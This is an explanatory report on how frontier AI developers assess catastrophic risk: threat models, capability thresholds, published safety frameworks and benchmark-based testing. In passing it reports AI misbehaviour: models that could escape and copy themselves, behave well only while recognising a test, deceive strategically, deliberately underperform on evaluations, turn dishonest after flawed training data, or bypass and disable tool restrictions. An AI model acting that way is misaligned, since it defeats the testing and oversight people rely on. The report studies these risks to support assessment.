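# Threat assessment of frontier AI models: how it is done and what best-practice reports ask developers to show

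## What a threat assessment is and who writes the standards

A threat assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is an inquiry into whether the model could help cause severe harm, and whether the risk that remains after protective measures are in place is low enough to accept. Such harms include a biological attack, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or an AI system acting on its own in ways its developer cannot stop. Companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind assess their own models this way, usually before releasing them, and publish some of their findings. Much of the literature calls this process "risk assessment".

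Threat assessments of this kind cover only frontier models, which are the most advanced general-purpose models (ones that can write, program, answer questions and do much else, like those behind ChatGPT). *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) counts a model as frontier if it comes close to or exceeds the average ability of the most capable existing models and also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. It includes the second condition because researchers understand novel models less well. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines a frontier model more simply, as a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds today's most advanced ones. Under either definition, a model can stop being frontier because better ones appear, even though it can still do as much harm as before.

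Most of the evidence in an assessment comes from capability evaluations. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by the large developers, defines these as structured tests of what a model can do in a given domain. Assessors still have to work out what a test score implies about danger in the world, and their reasoning can be wrong even when the score is right. Shevlane and colleagues also distinguished what a model is able to do from what it is inclined to do, and expected the second to be much harder to test. If a model states in a test that it doesn't object to being shut down, that is little evidence of how it would behave if it had a real opportunity to prevent a shutdown.

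A safeguard is any measure that keeps a capability from causing harm. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, monitoring, limiting who gets access, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

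### The steps in order

In August 2026, OpenAI publicly went through several of the steps when it assessed the cyber abilities of Astra, a model it had not yet released.

An assessment starts from a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a severe harm, by which steps, and where an AI model would help. Developers usually write the threat model with specialists in the relevant field. They then use it to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which they will add safeguards or restrict the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, called Critical. A model crosses it if it can independently find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

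The developer sets the threshold before it has the results. This order matters because a company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to judge its results tolerable. The UK government therefore wanted thresholds to rest on observations specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It acknowledged that the science of evaluation was too young to catch every risk this way, and that developers would also have to weigh less specific evidence, such as expert forecasts and unexpected findings from exploratory work.

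The developer then tests the new model. It may compare the model with one it has already judged acceptable, check whether the model supplies a particular skill that attackers now need but lack, or safely simulate the threat. OpenAI's preliminary results for Astra did not show that the model had reached the Critical level, but they were strong enough that the company could not rule it out. OpenAI therefore paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection of the weights. In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level.

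Residual risk is the risk that remains once such safeguards are in place. Developers use it to decide whether to continue training, use the model inside the company, release it to some customers or to everyone, or hold it back. The method gives the least guidance on this decision. The UK government suggested borrowing a criterion from other industries, for instance accepting a risk only once it is "as low as reasonably practicable". But METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Outsiders therefore have no agreed way to check a developer's decision, even when the developer has followed every step carefully.

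Developers also go through the chain more than once per model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages: research in sealed-off environments, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to others. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves between stages, and at each stage it tests the safeguards as well as the model. Shevlane and colleagues wanted testing to continue after release, because users find applications that nobody foresaw and developers keep changing the model.

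### From a 2023 paper to company policy

Shevlane and colleagues had already set out much of this scheme in a May 2023 paper. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic alongside academics and people from research non-profits, so developers helped write the standards from the beginning. The paper addressed a gap in testing. Researchers already tested models for bias, truthfulness and toxicity, but hardly any tests were aimed at extreme harm, for example tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

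"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes, as a rule of thumb, that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself. This assumption lets an assessor start from abilities, which can be tested, and leave the question of anyone's intentions until later. The paper lists nine abilities to look for: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, awareness of its own situation, and self-proliferation, meaning the ability to escape and run copies of itself. Test results would feed into a risk assessment, which would inform or even bind decisions on training, release and security. The paper acknowledges that this approach is limited because nobody can list every route to disaster in advance, models sometimes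 have abilities that no one has noticed, and a model that recognises a test could behave well for its duration.

METR introduced the idea of a company policy built around such tests the same year, and Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September. The UK government, which was about to host an international summit on AI safety, asked developers to publish their own policies beforehand and issued *Emerging processes* on 27 October as a guide for reading them. The guide covers nine processes, from reporting security flaws to auditing training data. The most relevant here, "responsible capability scaling", already contains almost the whole chain: assess the risk, set thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each, reassess the remaining risk, and be ready to pause if the safeguards are missing. For fast-moving models, it adds a lower buffer threshold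 that triggers action before the model reaches the dangerous one. The guide was not binding, and the government called it a potential menu.

OpenAI followed with the Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. When METR first surveyed the policies that August, it had three to compare. By December 2025 it had twelve. Six of the companies that had signed up, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had still not published one, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

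### What the twelve frameworks share

METR's December 2025 survey picks out nine elements and records which companies include each.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft of the model | 11 | Naver |
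| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of a model in use | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will not release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation | Testing that does not understate the model's ability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
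| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 12 | none |
| Updates | How the policy will change | 12 | none |

All twelve developers promise oversight and revision, but only seven commit to drawing out a model's full ability when they test it. This gap matters because a threshold gives no protection if the test understates what the model can do. The counts are also generous, since METR recorded whether each element was present and did not grade it. For example, Naver and Anthropic get the same mark on updates. Naver promises in one sentence that its framework will keep up with changing conditions, while Anthropic describes a procedure in which two named officers propose changes, the board approves them and a change log records the differences.

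The threat models overlap a good deal. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some developers add autonomous replication, mass persuasion, or models that deceive their makers. Political strategy, which was on the 2023 list, has no separate entry in METR's comparison. Cohere's framework is somewhat different because it mainly covers risks to the company's business customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs.

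As of November 2026 METR had not replaced this edition, and parts of it describe documents that are no longer in force, so the table is best read as a description of late 2025. The edition uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0, from February 2026, and the policy has since reached version 3.4. OpenAI was looking to revise the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

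### Whose best practice

"Best practice" can mean what the leading firms already do or what outsiders think they should do. The UK government's guide openly combined the two, listing processes that some developers had adopted alongside ideas that academics and campaigners were still discussing. METR calls its survey descriptive and warns against reading it as recommendations. In other reports, readers have to work out which meaning applies, and knowing who wrote the report helps.

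The Frontier Model Forum works mostly in the first sense. Its *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in mid-2025. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it, their representatives make up its operating board, and it does not lobby. The Forum based *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from July 2024, on interviews and workshops with its members' safety experts. These experts know things about testing frontier models that hardly anyone else can know, but they are also unlikely to call something best practice if none of their employers would do it.

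The Forum suggests that evaluators consider measuring marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already get from, say, a web search. This is sensible, since a model that only repeats a public web page adds little danger. But the advice can also serve developers' interests. The choice of baseline matters a great deal to them, because the more existing products can do, the smaller the marginal risk of the next one.

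METR's position is more mixed because it takes part in the system it describes, though this does not make its counts wrong. It takes no payment for assessing risk, but much of its work depends on access and free model use from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It also helped invent the kind of policy it now surveys, and it reviews individual companies' risk reports.

The research institutes are freer to ask for things no company does yet. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers write a risk report, with an argument for safety, whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Two co-authors of the 2023 paper came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. RAND, an American research institute with long ties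 to the defence establishment, devised a scale of security levels for protecting model weights, from defence against opportunistic criminals to defence against the most capable states. METR has to explain the scale in its notes on company policies, a sign that the industry can adopt an outsider's terms. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has published a paper on possible "tripwire" capabilities. Carnegie takes no institutional position on policy, according to a notice accompanying Singer and Munga's entry on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the recommendations in its publications are their authors' own.

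Governments also write standards, and they have their own interests. In 2023, the UK government insisted that safety measures should not stifle innovation. Its AI Security Institute tests models itself and is a partner of METR.

The two senses of "best practice" set very different standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. A developer that copied the best existing practices of all its peers would score well above the typical framework, but would still earn only a little over half of the available marks. The marks depend on the assessors' choice of criteria, which a developer could dispute. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reached a similar verdict on newer versions of the frameworks in *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It judged that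 they "have weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who decides.

The developers now want a standards body of their own. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on Finra, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers under government oversight. *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* (TechCentral) reported that independent experts would hold a majority on its board, and that developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, as *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported. Later that month *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) cited people familiar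 with the plan, who said the three companies hoped to launch by early 2027 and meant to go ahead without government oversight, so the body would share Finra's industry funding but not its supervision. On 29 September six developers, including these three, also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Center for AI Safety).

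## From a feared harm to a threat model and a threshold

Nobody can test a fear as broad as "AI will help terrorists", because there is nothing specific to measure and no test result would settle it. Threat modelling, which AI developers borrowed from cybersecurity and national security, narrows the fear until a developer can test for it and set a threshold.

### Choosing which harms to model

Developers first exclude most harms, such as bad advice or leaked data, because their ordinary policies cover them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four criteria for including a risk in a frontier AI safety framework: the model must add marginal risk, the harm must be severe and widespread, there must be a credible route to the harm, and the harm must be sudden or hard to reverse. As a guide to severity, the Forum cites the UK government's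 National Risk Register, which defines "catastrophic" events as those that kill more than 1,000 people or do tens of billions of pounds of damage.

A route can be credible without being likely. Credibility is the hardest of the four features to judge because AI developers rely mostly on expert opinion, whereas a nuclear engineer can count past component failures.

The Forum's members have largely settled on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes models that pursue aims nobody intended and models that automate AI research. Every member's framework covers at least two of them. However, the criteria favour sudden catastrophes. A harm that builds up slowly, such as a loss of trust in video evidence, would probably fail the fourth condition however large it became.

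Developers rarely justify their choice of risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve frameworks, found that OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk but don't explain why the risks they exclude don't meet those criteria. Cohere, by contrast, says it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them too immature.

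Almost no framework contains a process for finding risks that nobody has listed yet. Nine of the twelve scored zero on this, and the other three scored at most 10%. In its original Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised a dedicated workstream for new categories of risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers look for unfamiliar dangers, for instance by studying how people use released models. However, they have not committed to keep doing so.

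### Naming the attacker and the steps

An assessor can start from a catastrophe and ask how a model could contribute to it, or start from models' capabilities and ask where they might lead. The Forum recommends combining the two. An assessor who started only from known catastrophes would miss new kinds of harm, and one who considered only capabilities would produce many scenarios that never amount to a catastrophe.

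The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives the most detailed account of threat modeling. Developers study past attacks, survey experts, and run tabletop exercises in which specialists talk through a hypothetical incident step by step. They use the results to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses the attacker exploits, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. They write down their assumptions about the attacker's skills, tools and resources so that others can see where the scenario might be wrong.

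Which AI capabilities matter depends heavily on the attacker. Step-by-step help with a well-known attack can be useful to an amateur but is useless to a professional, who may instead benefit from help inventing a new attack that an amateur couldn't use. Most cyber thresholds concern people with little skill and leave out the best-resourced groups, although the Forum acknowledges that these groups may be able to do the greatest harm. It suggests that they may gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms. It also leaves open how to count a small amount of help given to thousands of amateurs, who might together overwhelm defenders even if none could do much damage alone.

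Once the developer has specified the attacker, it lays out the stages of the attack, which security specialists call the kill chain, and looks for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers now tend to fail or need the most resources. Helping attackers with a stage they already find easy makes little difference, so developers concentrate their tests and safeguards on the bottlenecks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reprints an example from Meta's framework that covers each step from feared harm to threshold. The feared outcome is a fully automated break-in at a large company with up-to-date defences. The break-in serves a goal such as extortion or the theft of trade secrets, and the model carries it out quickly or for much less than criminals charge. The condition on speed or cost sets the level of help that matters, because a model that costs as much as hiring a criminal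 adds little. Meta then names an ability it can test: reliably completing difficult capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level. In these security exercises, contestants break into a system to find hidden text.

Meta's last step is the weakest. An exercise gives the model a specific target, whereas a real attacker often doesn't know exactly what to look for. A high score is a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that the model could break into the company.

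### When the model can operate the tools itself

Many threat models assume that a person asks an AI system for advice and then does the work themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains why this assumption is becoming less reliable. An agent is an AI system that can plan, remember and operate other software over many steps. Biologists now have many specialised AI tools, some of which help design or modify biological systems. These tools are difficult to use without training in both biology and computing, which has kept many people from using them.

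An agent could lower that barrier by choosing a suitable tool, running it and interpreting the output for the user, even if the underlying model knew no more biology than before. A developer that tests only what its model knows could therefore miss most of the change.

Agents affect almost every part of a biological threat model. Non-experts may be able to attempt work that used to require training or institutional support. Experts may be able to do more damage than before, so a threshold written only for novices would miss part of the risk. The agent may also carry out some of the steps with little human involvement, which makes harmful activity harder to notice or interrupt. The Forum therefore wants developers to test models and tools together. A model's risk can rise after release even if its developer doesn't change it, because someone else may publish a better tool.

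The evidence for this is still early. The Forum cites a RAND study from June 2026 in which agents could already do initial tasks in selecting and operating biological tools, but it expects them to coordinate longer pieces of work only in the near future. A second RAND study, from July, suggests that restrictions built into individual tools won't be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. The brief draws on conversations with experts and describes its concerns as preliminary. It identifies ways harm could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

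### Two thresholds in sequence

Once a developer knows which kind of help to worry about, it has to decide how much of that help calls for action. The Frontier Model Forum finds two kinds of threshold in its members' frameworks. The first is the capability threshold, which the Forum calls an enabling capability threshold. Meta gives doctoral-level proficiency in biology as an example. A model that reaches such a threshold isn't necessarily dangerous in the setting its developer has in mind, but it needs closer assessment and probably stronger safeguards.

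The developer then applies a threshold for acceptable training or deployment, which sets how much residual risk it will accept. To do this, it considers together the model's abilities, the likely effectiveness of its safeguards, and society's capacity to cope with an attack. This sequence lets companies avoid building safeguards against abilities that no model has yet, while still committing in advance to act when a model gains them.

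The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. The members' frameworks are more similar in the general idea of the first threshold than in its wording. For Microsoft and OpenAI, the table lists the "High" level, but both also have a higher level called "Critical".

| Developer | Attacker it specifies | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, with roughly undergraduate knowledge | "Material" help in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation |
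| Anthropic | None | "Significantly" enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | None | "Sufficient" help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | None | Any of three outcomes, including an automated break-in at a well-protected company |
| Microsoft | Low to medium skill | "Meaningful" help in creating and conducting highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
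| OpenAI | None | Removing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably protected targets |

The thresholds repeatedly describe models that help people without expertise or carry out whole attacks without a person. But the words that set the level are vague. The Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement about what counts as "significant" help, which makes their thresholds hard to compare. Two companies could test equally capable models, get the same scores and reach opposite conclusions, even if both followed their own policies.

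The developer also has to decide what to compare the model with. It can use a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, or measure marginal risk against everything available now. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in June 2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model, before safeguards, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared models with the tools available at the time.

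A moving baseline can hide a steady rise in danger, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose five companies release models in turn, each slightly more useful to attackers than the last. Each model adds little to what was already available, but the fifth may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. The objection to a fixed baseline is that a careful company may hold back a model while its rivals release similar ones, and so lose business without making anyone much safer.

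OpenAI tried to limit the problem by attaching conditions. It may relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparable system without similar protection, but only if it confirms that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI judges the effect on overall risk itself, even though it wants to release the model.

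### Computing power, ability, outcome or risk

The Frontier Model Forum compares four bases for a threshold: training compute, capability, outcomes and risk. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest to measure, but more compute doesn't always mean greater danger. Capability thresholds track danger better and are the most common choice for cyber risk. Outcome thresholds, like Meta's, are based on how far a model would help bring about a particular disaster, which ties them closely to real harm but makes them harder to test. Risk thresholds specify how likely and how severe a harm can be before it becomes unacceptable.

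Risk thresholds address what people care about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. But nobody can measure such a probability with much confidence. In an invented case, 100 groups a year attempt an attack that would do this much damage, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02%. The chance of at least one success in a year rises from just under 1% to just under 2%, which exceeds the limit. No experiment with volunteers could detect such a small change in each group's chance of success.

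A capability threshold still depends on an estimate of risk, even a rough one, because nothing else can justify deciding that danger begins at this level of ability and not a higher one. SaferAI therefore wants developers to first state how much risk they accept, then pair each level of ability with a required level of protection and explain why the pair keeps the risk within the stated limit. For example, the required protection could be that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around a model's refusals succeed.

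None of the twelve frameworks sets an acceptable probability for a harm of a given severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's definition is more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company gives the probability it would accept for such an event, so a reader can't tell whether it would tolerate one chance in ten or one in a million.

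Some capability thresholds are at least specific. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself includes research progressing so fast that, for several months in a row, an advance like the one from its o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. Google DeepMind's threshold has become less specific. Version 2.0 of its framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The company may have had good reasons for the change, but outsiders can no longer check the threshold against a figure.

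For cyber risk, the Forum suggests that a developer could use training compute to pick out the models that need attention, then compare each with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have materially changed. This would save effort, but it wouldn't determine what level of ability is too high.

### The green, yellow and red zones

In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, developed a framework whose thresholds depend partly on the setting in which a model is used. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the framework's first version to 18 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

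The framework analyses each threat by its deployment environment (where the model operates and under what controls), its threat source (who or what would cause the harm), and its enabling capability (what the model would have to be able to do). A threat scenario is a particular combination of the three. Red lines mark outcomes that the framework treats as intolerable, and yellow lines mark scenarios that could lead to those outcomes and serve as early warnings.

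The lines divide models into three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model routinely, with continued monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The developer of a red-zone model should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. The zones are easier to understand than most companies' thresholds because each comes with an instruction.

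In the July 2025 results, no model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and strategic deception, although some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached yellow. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory couldn't rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and it wanted more detailed threat modelling before making a stronger claim. It also tested groups of agents colluding in fraud but assigned no zone, because this risk depends on more than a single model's ability.

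One organisation rated many companies' models on the same scale, so its results are easier to compare than the companies' own. But those results describe models from mid-2025, and the reassuring cyber result in particular is out of date now that OpenAI has confirmed that Astra reached its highest cyber threshold.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated five of the seven risk areas with 13 newer models. On standard security challenges, the models quickly solved easy and moderately difficult tasks, but they consistently failed those that required long planning and rarely recovered from an initial mistake. In another experiment, models became dishonest in unrelated areas after training on data in which only 1–5% of the examples were flawed. This complicates threat modelling because a developer could introduce the danger by accident,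 and a search for malicious users wouldn't find it.

The Shanghai approach is most useful for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) adapts a second version of the framework to these models and adds societal resilience as a fourth dimension. Concordia AI wrote the adaptation with the Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't monitor users, stop them from removing safeguards or take the model back. The same ability is therefore more likely to lead to harm, so Tse and colleagues want lower thresholds for triggering action before release than for a closed model.

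They also expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and modifying these models takes expensive hardware and expertise. Most company frameworks give the least attention to such attackers. Their framework leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases this risk.

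### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* judged published policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI grouped its 65 criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Each framework was scored from 0% to 100% on each criterion, where 10% meant that the developer barely acknowledged the subject and 50% that it addressed it moderately well with important gaps. A phrase like "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. One researcher scored each area, and two others then reviewed the scores for consistency.

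The two areas that matter most here are risk identification, which includes threat modelling, and risk analysis, which includes thresholds.

| Developer | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% |
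| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% |

No developer reached a third of the marks in either area. Meta and xAI scored highest on threat modelling, with 41% and 31%, because they published concrete scenarios or chains of events. Developers also have the least to learn from one another in risk analysis, because a framework that combined the best existing practices would score only 39% there, compared with 75% for governance. Companies could copy governance structures such as board risk committees from banks, but a reliable method for estimating the risk of a new AI model may not exist yet.

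SaferAI graded what the frameworks promise, not how safe the companies are, so a company that ignored its detailed policy would outscore one with careful internal practices but a short policy. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a rating that considers companies' wider conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third.

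One of its examples shows why the promises matter anyway. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. The draft did not bind xAI, but setting thresholds in advance is supposed to prevent a developer from dropping them after its model exceeds them.

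SaferAI also found that developers rarely commit to having outsiders validate their threat models. Only Anthropic's framework mentioned such validation, and only for protecting its models from theft. For biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, each company decides for itself whether its threat model has the right attacker and the right steps. Developers do consult outside experts and commission studies, as the Frontier Model Forum describes, but an expert who contributes to a threat model usually can't reject the finished version. Errors in a threat model are also hard to catch later, because every subsequent test is designed to detect the help that the threat model predicted.

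### What developers can reasonably keep private

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Adding detail to a threat model for a biological attack makes it more useful to attackers as well as assessors. A complete one would show readers which steps defeat most people who try, and what kind of help would get them past those steps. Publishing the exact tests is also a problem because solutions to public security challenges can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill.

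Both reasons apply to the details, but they don't justify hiding which outcome a developer fears, what sort of attacker it has in mind or how much help it considers too much. Meta has published threat scenarios and xAI an outline of how AI could contribute to a biological or chemical weapon, so companies evidently consider some disclosure safe. Developers may also stay vague because precise commitments expose them to legal liability. SaferAI acknowledges this but has little sympathy, because it thinks frameworks exist partly to create that kind of accountability.

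Developers could publish an outline of each threat model and show the details privately to people they trust. The Frontier Model Forum already accepts both public and private sharing of information about safeguards, and the same could work for threat models. This would protect the public only if the company had to give outsiders access and they were free to disagree. xAI's August 2025 framework says the company "may" give unredacted versions of its publications to vetted outside testers or government agencies.

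## Three ways to test for a dangerous capability

Once a developer has set a capability threshold, it has to find out whether a new model crosses that threshold. The most direct test, letting people attempt the harm with the model's help, can't be done with a biological weapon, so developers test something safer and infer the danger from the result.

The Frontier Model Forum names three kinds of test. A relative capability assessment compares the model with an older one, a bottleneck assessment tests for one skill that attackers lack, and a threat simulation assessment safely imitates much of an attack. Comparisons take the fewest resources but require the most reasoning to infer risk from a score, while simulations are the most direct but also the slowest. In the Forum's outline, a developer starts with a comparison and runs the other kinds of test only if the result is inconclusive, although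 developers may also run different kinds in parallel.

### Comparing a new model with an older one

In a relative capability assessment, the developer runs both models through the same benchmarks, which are standardised sets of questions or tasks. The benchmarks needn't concern weapons. In 2025 the Forum's examples included a graduate-level science quiz, a set of real programming problems, and LAB-Bench, which tests practical skills in biology research. General tests are useful because models that reason better overall tend to do better in specialised fields.

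There are two ways to infer risk from the scores. If the new model is less capable than an older one that was safe without safeguards, it should be safe without them too. If it's about as capable as an older model that was safe with safeguards, it should be safe with similar ones. Both arguments rely on the older model's risk assessment instead of a new one, so any mistake in that assessment carries over.

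These assessments take only days because they are mostly automated. Some developers skip even these for models trained with little computing power, unless the model is specialised, such as one trained mostly on biological sequences. Others run light versions during training to catch sudden jumps in capability. The Forum recommends investigating unexpectedly low scores as well, since the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

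In an invented example, a reference model that its developer has judged safe without safeguards scores 66 out of 100, and three new models score 61, 68 and 75. Each score has a margin of error of 3 points, at 95% confidence. Because both scores in a comparison are uncertain, the difference between them has a larger margin of error, √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points.

| New model's score | Difference from 66 | What the developer can conclude | Next step |
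|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 5 lower | The model is less capable than the reference | No further test |
| 68 | 2 higher | The scores don't separate the two models | Depends on how near the threshold is |
| 75 | 9 higher | The model is more capable than the reference | Bottleneck assessment |

The model that scored 68 is hard to judge, because it may be no better than the reference or about 6 points better. If the reference was far below the capability threshold, the developer can reasonably accept the new model, because even a large error wouldn't bring it close. If the reference was near the threshold, a small gain in score could mean a real gain in dangerous ability, so the developer should test further. The Forum leans towards testing too many models, since overlooking a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

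The developer should also keep the original reference. If it accepts the model at 68 and uses that as its next reference, a later model at 72 will also pass, because it is only 4 points higher. Compared with the original 66, the later model would be 6 points higher and would need further testing. The Forum describes this "risk creep" between competing companies, but here it happens within one.

Real margins are often wider than 3 points. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents 20 tasks drawn from real laboratory records, in which the agents had to choose the next experiment. Their benchmark, *LabBench*, is different from the older LAB-Bench. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria (95% interval 34% to 48%) and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5% (33% to 49%), so the results don't establish which is better. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks,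 so cutting it from about 7 points to 3 would take roughly 110 tasks of this kind. A set that large is expensive because biologists have to verify every task.

Equal scores can also hide differences that matter to an attacker. Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35.

The comparison is least reliable when a model gains a new kind of ability. A model that can interpret photographs of laboratory work might help a novice more than its predecessor did, even if it scores lower on general tests. The Forum wants specialists to examine such abilities separately. It also warns that developers run and score the same benchmark in different ways, so a company can compare its own models more reliably than it can compare them with a competitor's.

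### When most questions stop being informative

A benchmark is saturated when the best models answer nearly every question correctly. A relative capability assessment that uses a saturated benchmark will show no difference between a model and its more capable successor, even if the real difference is large.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, which RAND published in August 2026, Ellison, Lee and colleagues looked for this problem in tests of biological knowledge and skill that could serve both medicine and weapons. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the record of which models got which questions right. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's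 difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

This is more useful than an average score, which can make a large gain on hard questions look modest. Suppose that two models have abilities of 1 and 2 and that a is 1 for every question. On an easy question with a difficulty of −3, the weaker model is right 98% of the time and the stronger one 99%. On a hard question with a difficulty of 1.5, they are right 38% and 62% of the time. If 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions are like the easy one and 20 are like the hard one, the total score rises only from 86 to 92, because the two models do almost equally well on the easy questions.

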